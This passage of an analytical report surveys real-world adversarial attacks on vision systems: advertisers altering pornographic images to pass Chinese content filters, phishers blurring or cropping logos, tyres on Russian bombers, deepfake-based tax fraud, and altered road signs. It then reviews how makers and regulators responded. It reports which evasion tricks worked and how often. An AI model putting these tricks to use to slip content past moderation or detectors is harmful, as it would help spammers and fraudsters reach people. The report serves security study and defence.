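The cases so far come mostly from researchers, security firms, artists and hobbyists who wanted to publish their findings. Criminals and armies seldom explain their methods, so outsiders have to infer them from what is left behind. The best evidence comes from the web, where researchers can collect thousands of altered pictures.

### Adverts altered to pass pornography filters

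Chinese social networks prohibit pornography, but advertisers of sex apps and gambling sites still use it to attract customers, altering the pictures to get past automatic filters. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched for such adverts on the discussion forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. Between March and August 2018, their programs downloaded about 3.81 million images from Tieba and 229,000 from comments on Weibo. The Tieba program repeatedly checked the newest posts to collect pictures before moderators deleted them.

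The team's detector, Malèna, sorted the images in three steps. It first kept those with text or a QR code, because an advert has to tell customers where to go. It then found the people in each picture and checked each person separately for sexual content, which reduced the effect of noise elsewhere in the image. Finally, it ran the remaining pictures through filters from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and reported any that at least one of the four had missed.

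Malèna reported 4,353 pictures, about one in 930. The advertisers had used seven kinds of change, often several at once:

| Change to the picture | Share of the 4,353 adverts |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick wall | 3.0% |
| Making it semi-transparent over another image | 1.0% |

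All four filters missed 35.6% of the pictures. Yahoo's filter did best, catching 39.7%, while Clarifai's caught 28.5%. These figures make the filters look worse than they are, because the sample excluded any picture that all four had caught.

A picture's presence on Tieba doesn't prove that it evaded the forum's own checks either. Baidu runs the forum, and its filter flagged 35.5% of the sample. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the adverts. An advertiser could therefore get an altered picture past a filter and still lose the account.

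A separate experiment gives better evidence that the changes work. Yuan and colleagues took 250 unaltered pornographic pictures, applied five of the changes at four settings each, and ran the altered pictures through Google's and Yahoo's filters. A little noise helped pictures get through, but adding more had little further effect. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees made it harder to detect, but rotating it by 90 or 180 degrees made little difference. Green pictures were the hardest to detect and red ones the easiest, probably because red is closest to the colour of skin.

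The researchers also searched all their finds for laboratory-style adversarial examples, with changes that people can hardly see, and found none that passed all four filters. To check that Malèna could have found such pictures, they generated 200 to fool Yahoo's filter. Yahoo's filter missed all 200, and Malèna caught 196.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that the advertisers probably chose from a fixed set of tricks rather than computing gradients. This is likely, but the search was narrow and would have missed a computed pattern that people could see or one that fooled only one filter. Noise was the most common trick, and a person cannot easily tell random noise from a visible computed pattern.

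The largest campaign supports their conclusion. It used 1,325 pictures, of which 1,238 were variants of one image with different combinations of noise, blur, colour and covering, so the advertiser didn't need any particular variant to stay online.

Some advertisers targeted a particular QR code scanner. ZBar, a common open-source scanner, could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes in the Tieba adverts, but WeChat, the messaging app the customers used, could. Such tricks may be less common outside China, in countries where the rules are looser. A smaller check on Twitter found six altered adverts among 80,000 images.

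### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords or card details. Some detectors check whether the logo and layout in an image of the page match a brand that doesn't own the web address. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined a security company's commercial detector of this type, which combines several image classifiers.

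In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. The study covered the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. For these domains, the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 screenshots and stopped when they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples.

The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. The phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped elements on 20. Sixteen pages had no company name, 13 had no logo and 12 had a different logo. A few pages misspelled words that a detector might look for, such as "Passwrd" for "Password". Phishers have used similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

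The detector gave uncertain results on the 4,500 or so discarded pages because they looked unlike its training pictures, for instance after a company had introduced a new logo or changed its background images. There were about 45 of these pages for every page with a suspected trick.

The sample included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it left out the most successful attacks, which the detector confidently accepted as harmless. If any phisher had computed a very effective pattern, this method would probably have missed it. The study therefore shows which tricks made the detector uncertain, but not how often phishing pages escaped it.

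Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out gradient methods even for the 100 pages, since only the attackers could confirm how they made them. Their project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* provides the screenshots. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) used pages from this set in a study with 126 people. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, while most people easily recognised others. The paper repeats the warning about inferring a phisher's method, and its authors could not test their own guesses because they had no access to the commercial detector.

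Attackers have good reasons to prefer simple tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom is a Meta employee, describe how Facebook checks a post for spam in four layers. The first layer looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts and the third for suspicious activity. Only the fourth examines the content with the kind of model that researchers usually attack. The first layer would stop a program that sent thousands of slightly different pictures to estimate a gradient. A spammer whose post disappears also doesn't learn which layer caught it.

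A 2021 phishing competition limited queries only through its scoring. Contestants had to alter the code of ten pages so that seven detectors accepted them, without changing how the pages looked. The winning team planned to copy the detectors with surrogate models, but switched to manual changes based on its knowledge of web pages when it noticed how few queries its rivals had made. It used 320 queries, and the work took two people 42 days. The third-place contestant, working alone, used 608 queries and took 12 days. A criminal would probably prefer the faster method, although research papers usually rank attacks by the number of queries.

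These detectors analyse web code, so the competition provides little evidence about patterns on road signs. But the economic argument still applies. An attacker will compute a pattern only if nothing easier works, and in both web studies easy methods often worked.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known military case is low-tech. A satellite picture from August 2023 showed car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels air base. Later pictures showed other covered aircraft. Some observers thought the tyres might give a little protection against drones.

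In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a public discussion about AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treated this as confirmation that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare their view of a target with stored pictures. The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024) described this only as the tactic's likely aim.

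The headlines went further than Moore's quoted words. She called the tyres an unclassified example and described models that look for a plane in a picture taken from above. She did not mention a missile that missed, a test of a missile's seeker or a Russian order explaining the tyres. The motive is still plausible. The War Zone notes that Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which use infrared images to find their targets in the last part of the flight. But an infrared image depends largely on heat, so tyres that confuse a model trained on ordinary photographs may affect these missiles differently.

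In a large raid on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with drones that had AI-based guidance, according to OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025). The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) describes footage of drones targeting aircraft with tyres on their wings.

The SBU said that human operators also piloted the drones in the raid. The software flew them along a planned route if the signal failed. A person watching the video can recognise a bomber under tyres, so the raid does not show that the tyres are useless against image matching. None of these accounts compares how often the same weapon finds covered and uncovered aircraft, which would be needed to measure the tyres' effect.

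If Russia did intend to confuse software, the tyres were a hiding attack that needed no computed pattern. Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the ground at Engels, probably to draw weapons towards false targets. That would be an appearing attack. Moore's main concern was how fast a defender can respond, so she wanted soldiers to be able to label pictures of the changed aircraft and retrain a model themselves. She argued that if this takes six months, the opponent can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

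### A tax fraud with manipulated video

Criminals in Shanghai committed tax-invoice fraud by deceiving a face recognition system that a government service used to approve invoices. They obtained photographs of other people, turned them into moving deepfakes (realistic computer-generated video) that responded as a live person would, and issued invoices in those people's names. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) summarises the case from a Wall Street Journal article.

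Raff and colleagues put the sum at $77 million. They do not explain how the invoices were turned into money, so the figure may be the value of the invoices rather than the loss.

The video got past liveness detection, like a photograph held up to a phone, whereas adversarial glasses exploit an error in the comparison of faces. Training the recognition model to resist adversarial patterns would not have stopped this fraud, because the model matched the faces correctly. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or, better still, registering users in person and having them sign each invoice with a cryptographic key. A key would also defeat adversarial glasses, since the criminal would need more than a face.

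### Misreadings that nobody intended

Vision systems can misread objects without any attack. Tesla drivers have shared videos in which their cars mistook a restaurant's sign for a stop sign and the moon for a yellow traffic light. In the restaurant case, the car's display shows a stop sign that isn't there, as it would in an appearing attack.

Such videos show that an error is possible, but not how common it is, because people rarely film the restaurant signs that a car correctly ignores. A useful error rate would require counting all the signs passed and the errors among them, on ordinary roads and in ordinary weather. Such figures exist for the 2009 prototype, but it was not on sale, and the Negev tests gave none for unaltered signs.

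Without that rate, nobody can say how much danger an attacker adds. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a car passes 10,000 speed limit signs a year and misreads 100 of them. Someone then alters a sign on the driver's way to work so that the car misreads it every time, and a road crew replaces it after ten trips. The attack adds ten errors to the usual 100. If the car normally misreads only one sign in 10,000, the same attack raises the yearly total from one to eleven.

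The risk depends on where errors happen as well as how many there are. Many ordinary errors happen where they do no harm, but an attacker can choose a school street or a motorway exit, and the altered sign may mislead every car of the same model that passes. However, carmakers already have to protect drivers from ordinary errors, with map checks or limits on sudden changes of speed, and those protections work whether or not somebody caused the error.

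Ordinary errors also matter when engineers decide whether to defend a model, because a model trained to resist attacks usually makes more mistakes on normal inputs. Raff and colleagues calculate when the defence is worth the extra mistakes. In their example, a model classifies 95% of normal inputs correctly and 1% of all inputs are attacks. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the calculation assumes that all of them succeed. The model also misclassifies 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, for a total of 595 errors.

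A resistant model treats an attack like any other input. To make no more than 595 errors, it has to be right at least 94.05% of the time. It can therefore lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. In general, the loss has to stay below

z = A × p

where A is the accuracy of the normal model and p is the share of attacks. The formula assumes that all errors cost the same and leaves out the cost of training.

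Altered road signs are surely much rarer than one in a hundred. If one sign in 100,000 is altered, the allowed loss of normal accuracy falls to about a thousandth of a percentage point, and a defence that reduces normal accuracy by almost any amount would cause more errors than it prevents. But if each attack does a thousand times as much harm as an ordinary error, the allowed loss rises to about 0.9 points. The decision depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, and neither is known for road signs.

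### What the incident databases count

Two public collections seem the obvious places to find out how often attacks happen. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm and near-harm involving AI systems. MITRE ATLAS, run by the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues methods of attacking AI systems and illustrates them with case studies.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These numbers are small, but a keyword search can miss relevant reports, because a journalist who describes a "tricked" or "hacked" camera may use neither term.

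Counting entries in the AI Incident Database can also overstate the number of attacks, because an entry may record a demonstration. One entry covers Tencent Keen Security Lab's test on a Tesla, in which only the researchers used stickers to steer a car. A reader has to open an entry to find out whether anyone outside the test was at risk.

ATLAS has the same problem. Raff and colleagues examined cases from its list, together with some well-known papers presented as practical or realistic. They excluded cases that had no further documentation or in which people used no automated method, which left eight. They then asked whether each of the eight had happened outside academia and with malicious intent.

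Six of the eight cases were academic experiments or flaws that someone had reported to the company. One was a printed patch on a hat, meant to prevent face recognition. Raff and colleagues objected that the patch was much less effective against other models and that an obvious sticker on a hat would attract attention. In the seventh case, Google accused Microsoft of copying its results in Microsoft's search engine, but this did not involve using machine learning to attack a model.

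The eighth case, the tax fraud, is the only one in which criminals stole money by deceiving a recognition system, though the system matched the faces correctly. The list therefore contains at most one real case of an adversarial example, and only if the tax fraud counts as one.

### No known crash from an altered sign

As of 7 October 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a crash, prosecution or official investigation attributed to an adversarially altered road sign. In a 2019 review, Yuan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found evidence of real attacks using adversarial examples on systems such as self-driving cars or face recognition. In a 2023 review, Raff and colleagues still described a lack of observed attacks, which they attributed to how hard it is to obtain inside knowledge of a model.

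Drivers who cover their number plates, like the one in Queens, want to avoid being recorded. Making a stranger's car misread a sign brings no such benefit, and someone who only wants to cause a crash can remove the sign.

The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that nobody has tried one. Investigators would first have to suspect the sign, but some stickers look like graffiti, and a projected sign disappears when the attacker switches off the projector. Because the driver remains responsible for the car, investigators may stop once they establish that the driver was speeding or failed to brake. To go further, they would need the camera's images and a record of what the software detected. Even then, they would have to rule out an ordinary misreading, which is difficult when the normal error rate is unknown.

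Suppose investigators would recognise one in twenty such attacks. If thirteen attacks had taken place, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.95^13, or about 51%. For a hundred attacks, it would be less than 1%. A record with no cases is therefore compatible with a handful of attacks, but much harder to reconcile with hundreds.

The lack of reported attacks also comes from a period when few cars could do much in response to a false sign. Many sign readers only display what they detect, and a driver who notices a wrong number ignores it. As more cars adjust their speed or stop without asking the driver, the same sticker could do more harm, so the past record is weaker evidence about the risk to those cars.

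## How makers, researchers and regulators responded

Makers have so far had to respond to researchers, not crash investigators, and in most of their responses they assume that a driver can correct the car. The table compares the responses. A dash in the last column means outsiders had nothing to test.

| Case | When the maker knew | Reply in brief | Fix announced | Outside test of the reply or fix |
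|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, 2016 | Told, date not given | None reported | None reported | – |
| Tesla Model S, wipers and lane, 2019 | Before publication | Altered surroundings; driver can override | Only for the break-in | None reported |
| Unnamed car in the Negev, 2019 | Not reported | None reported | None reported | – |
| Mobileye 630, projected signs, 2019 | Unclear; a reporter asked for a response | Not a flaw, since it read a sign | None reported | – |
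| 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera, tape, 2020 | 27 September 2019 (Tesla), 3 October 2019 (Mobileye) | Newer cameras cope; a person could misread it too | None for the existing cameras | One 2020 car, very limited |
| Tesla Model X and Mobileye 630, phantoms, 2020 | From May 2020 | Tesla: the driver must be attentive | None reported | – |
| 19 Android phones, 2021 | Not reported | None reported | None reported | – |
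| Four cars from four brands, 2025 | Before publication | None published | None reported | – |
| Two cars, generated false signs, 2025 | Told, date not given | None published | None reported | – |
| Flock camera, patterned Toyota, 2026 | Not reported | None reported | None reported | – |

Only four of the ten cases drew a public reply, all from Tesla or Mobileye. Neither company announced a fix for misreadings by cameras already in use. Tesla's updates patched the vulnerability that the Tencent researchers had used to break in, and Mobileye pointed to newer products.

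Tesla's bug bounty may have encouraged researchers to focus on break-ins. According to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, the programme paid up to $15,000 for a flaw, but the report that included the lane-sticker attack did not qualify.

### When the usual replies hold

The reply that the driver remains responsible is a good one when the error is harmless or develops slowly. For example, if a Tesla misread the tape and its cruise control accelerated at 2 m/s², the car would take about 11 seconds to go from 35 to 85 mph, long enough for most drivers to notice and brake.

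Drivers have much less time to react to the lane stickers. At 30 mph, a driver who takes a second and a half to notice the drift and turn the wheel will already have travelled about 20 metres. In the middle of a junction, that may be too late. Tesla nevertheless told FreightWaves that the lane attack was "not a realistic concern".

According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Mobileye responded to the tape test by saying that it had not designed the camera for full autonomy. That is a fair description of the product, but a maker who puts a similar camera in a driverless car would need a different answer.

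Tesla's other main argument was that somebody had altered the surroundings. Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, agreed. He told FreightWaves that the stickers were "more akin to a booby trap" than to a software bug, and that it would be extremely difficult to set a proper limit for this kind of intervention.

Dans is right that no maker can prepare for every object someone might put on a road, but a maker does not have to foresee every pattern to stop the car from following a line into oncoming traffic. And while most booby traps also endanger human drivers, a few stickers on the ground would hardly mislead a person.

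The argument is stronger when the attack needs unlikely equipment, such as a television in front of the windscreen or a lamp synchronised with the camera. It doesn't depend on a driver, so it applies equally to driverless cars. The harm could be greater with a driverless car, though, because a robotaxi fleet may run the same software on the same streets all day, with nobody at the wheel to notice the first mistake.

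Mobileye's reply that newer cameras are not affected is useful only if it is true and the old cameras soon go out of use. The only evidence for it is Mobileye's word and one 2020 car that McAfee could not fool. McAfee wrote that the newest version would take quite some time to become widespread, and that a sizeable share of the Teslas in use still had the vulnerable one.

Newer cars can also be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues tested four cars, and one with a model year of 2023 or 2024 missed stop signs altered with methods from 2018 and 2019. Mobileye's reply would be more useful to a robotaxi company than to a carmaker, because a robotaxi company owns its cars and can withdraw the older ones, but it would still need to test the new ones.

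### What checks inside the car can stop

Attacks that hide a sign need different defences from attacks that fake one. If a car remembers signs, a defence against hiding has to work only once during the approach, because the car then stores the real sign. Wang and colleagues point out that a defence against fake signs has to work every time the car could store one.

Researchers calculated how far apart the success rates of the two attacks in *Seeing isn't Believing* could be, using detection rates from research models that the patterns were not designed to fool. Against a system that remembers the signs it has detected, the hiding attack would succeed 12.4% of the time and the false sign 64.2%. Makers therefore have more to gain from checks that catch false signs, but those checks are also harder to get right.

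Map data can help against hidden and false speed limits, as long as the data is correct and the limit is not temporary. The evidence that products check speed limits against map data comes from the makers' own manuals, and neither of the 2025 experiments on production cars measured how much this helps.

Under the European rule, a real sign overrides the map, but displaying a speed limit and accelerating to it are still separate decisions. A car could display the false 85 but wait for the map or the driver to confirm it before speeding up.

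A car can also check whether a speed limit is plausible for the road and reject one that isn't, such as a jump from 35 to 85 mph on a residential street. This check would stop the crudest false limits without any knowledge of the pattern used in the attack. It would probably let through a change from 35 to 45 mph, and it would not help if the sign were hidden. None of the replies from Tesla or Mobileye describes such a check, and the 2016 Teslas evidently had none strict enough to reject the 85.

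Requiring detections to agree across several frames stops very short flashes, but the brief phantom signs that fooled the Mobileye device and the Tesla suggest that neither product required many frames. Printed signs are harder to stop this way because they stay in view, and the generated posters of 2025 got past any filtering the cars did.

Requiring too many consecutive detections also helps an attacker who wants to hide a sign. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a car needs ten detections in a row and its detector finds an unaltered sign in 99% of frames. The car then accepts the sign in 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of ten-frame stretches. A sticker that fools the detector in one frame out of five reduces this to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Requiring only seven detections in ten frames would raise it to about 88%. The calculation treats frames as independent, which they are not, but it shows why a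 maker cannot simply keep raising the number of detections required.

Radar or lidar can reveal that a projected pedestrian is not real, but neither can expose an altered speed limit because they cannot detect the number printed on a sign. The car must also act on the extra sensor's data, which the Model X apparently did not do with its radar. A second camera is a weaker safeguard than a different kind of sensor, since the University of Florida's 2026 experiments showed that repeated patterns can confuse a pair of cameras.

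A maker can retrain the network on pictures that include altered signs. The 2016 experiments on handwritten digits showed that this works best against attacks like those in the training set. It does little against a projected stop sign, because the network already classifies the image correctly.

Mobileye told McAfee that its newer versions "address these use cases", but McAfee did not specify in its post whether this meant retraining, a plausibility limit or something else. The best recent evidence on retraining, the vulnerable car in the 2025 tests, is discouraging. If the car's maker trained the camera on altered signs, the training did not cover two methods that had been public for years.

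Wang and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons for that car's weakness, but they tested neither. The maker may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or the car may run an older model because research takes a long time to reach production. Tuning to avoid false alarms would be a familiar trade-off, because a system that demands more certainty before it reports a sign is also easier to trick into missing one.

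### How researchers changed their practice

Researchers now put more effort into testing how the finished car behaves. In the four-car study, every car displayed its unaltered signs on all three passes, so Wang and colleagues could attribute a missed sign to the attack with some confidence. In the generated-poster study, the researchers also cleared the car's memory between passes.

These tests are slow because someone has to change the signs and drive back to the start after each pass. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car model to make three passes by each of 14 signs. They estimate that 30 passes per sign would take at least 10 hours, during which the light would change completely, though their own figures imply more than 20 hours. They could have spread the passes over several afternoons with similar light, which would also have shown whether the result held from one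 day to the next.

The paper also argues that more passes might be unnecessary because identical results are enough to confirm the hypothesis. That is wrong, because an attack that works only 80% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about half the time.

Research on these attacks has become more open in some ways. McAfee published a table of its tests, conditions and equipment. Wang and colleagues promised to release their code and data, which would save others from having to rebuild the attacks.

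In 2016, some teams already told the maker before publishing. The larger change since then is in whether makers are named. McAfee named both companies and gave the dates it informed them, so readers could judge how long each had had to act. The makers in the 2025 study stayed anonymous under their disclosure agreement, so they did not have to answer in public. This may be why the table has no replies from carmakers after 2020.

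Mobileye states on its page for reporting security flaws that it "does not allow public disclosure of any identified vulnerabilities". McAfee's policy is to give a maker 90 days' notice before publication, which puts some pressure on the maker to respond. Without a deadline, drivers may never learn that their camera has a known weakness, particularly if the maker has decided not to repair the older version.

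### What the vehicle rules require

None of the rules described here appears to require makers to test cars with altered signs, although the cybersecurity rules could lead to such a test. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. The United States does not apply it.

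The maker must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protections. The approval authority, alone or with the maker, then tests a sample of these protections, mainly those against risks the assessment rated high. A test with altered signs is therefore likely only if the maker's assessment rates them as a serious risk.

There are arguments in the regulation's text both ways on whether it should. In favour, the assessment has to cover a long table of threats "as well as any other relevant risk". The table includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information they collect. One recommended protection against falsified driving data is to compare data from different sources, as a map check does.

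UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component of the car. Its example of manipulated sensor information is a magnet held to a sensor on the gearbox. It lists interference with sensors among threats to the car's external connections, but the protection it matches to that threat is security for systems with remote access, which wouldn't protect against a sticker.

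The table does not include altered signs. A British proposal to revise it in April 2026 focuses on false messages, malicious code and unauthorised access, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), an entry in a registry of vehicle rules. A maker could therefore leave altered signs out of its assessment and defend the omission. The omission has become harder to defend since 2025, because the authority could point to a published attack that worked every time on a car already on sale.

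The regulation also requires a maker's security management to cover a model until the last vehicle of that type is off the road, and requires the maker to report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. If a regulator counted an altered sign as an attack, the reply that "newer hardware is not affected" would no longer be sufficient for an approved model.

The vehicle must also be able to supply data for analysing attempted or successful attacks. Such data could help investigators who suspect that a sign caused a crash, but the regulation doesn't specify that the car must keep camera images.

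The European Commission's rules on speed assistance treat a system's performance on public roads in the EU as one of the essential features of an approved vehicle type. This is a sensible measure of ordinary reliability, but altered signs are so rare on those roads that a car could do very well and still misread every sign with tape on it.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations cover cars, buses and lorries, and set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation.

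The Japanese co-chair of the working group explained in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on a safety case (the maker's documented argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A fixed test with altered signs would fit poorly into such a system. However, the maker of a driverless car can't assign responsibility to a driver in its safety case, so it has to explain what the car does when the camera is wrong.

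### How far the AI Act reaches

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make a model make a mistake, which the Act calls adversarial examples. It doesn't prescribe a particular test.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act lists the type-approval laws for vehicles separately, in Section B of its first annex. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, leaves only a few provisions in force for high-risk systems in that group, and Article 15 is not among them. Some of the remaining provisions amend the vehicle laws themselves, so the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for cars. Protection against adversarial examples could reach cars that way, but only once such rules exist.

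The 2026 changes also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of these products against requirements that include Article 15. In such a test, a carmaker could drive a car past altered signs under a plan agreed with the authorities. The tests are optional for both member states and makers.

Article 15 will have more effect on some face recognition systems. The Act lists remote biometric identification, such as picking out individuals in a crowd, as a high-risk use, but not unlocking a phone with its owner's face. The requirements for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. The European Union has added a provision under which a listed system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

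Two further documents offer guidance but have no legal force of their own. ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and it binds a maker only if a law or contract refers to it. UNECE lists three standards as examples of what approval staff should know, but ISO/PAS 8800 is not among them. The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classes altered inputs as evasion attacks and gives engineers and regulators a common vocabulary for them. A carmaker can use it to decide what to test, but it doesn't set a pass mark for a sign reader.
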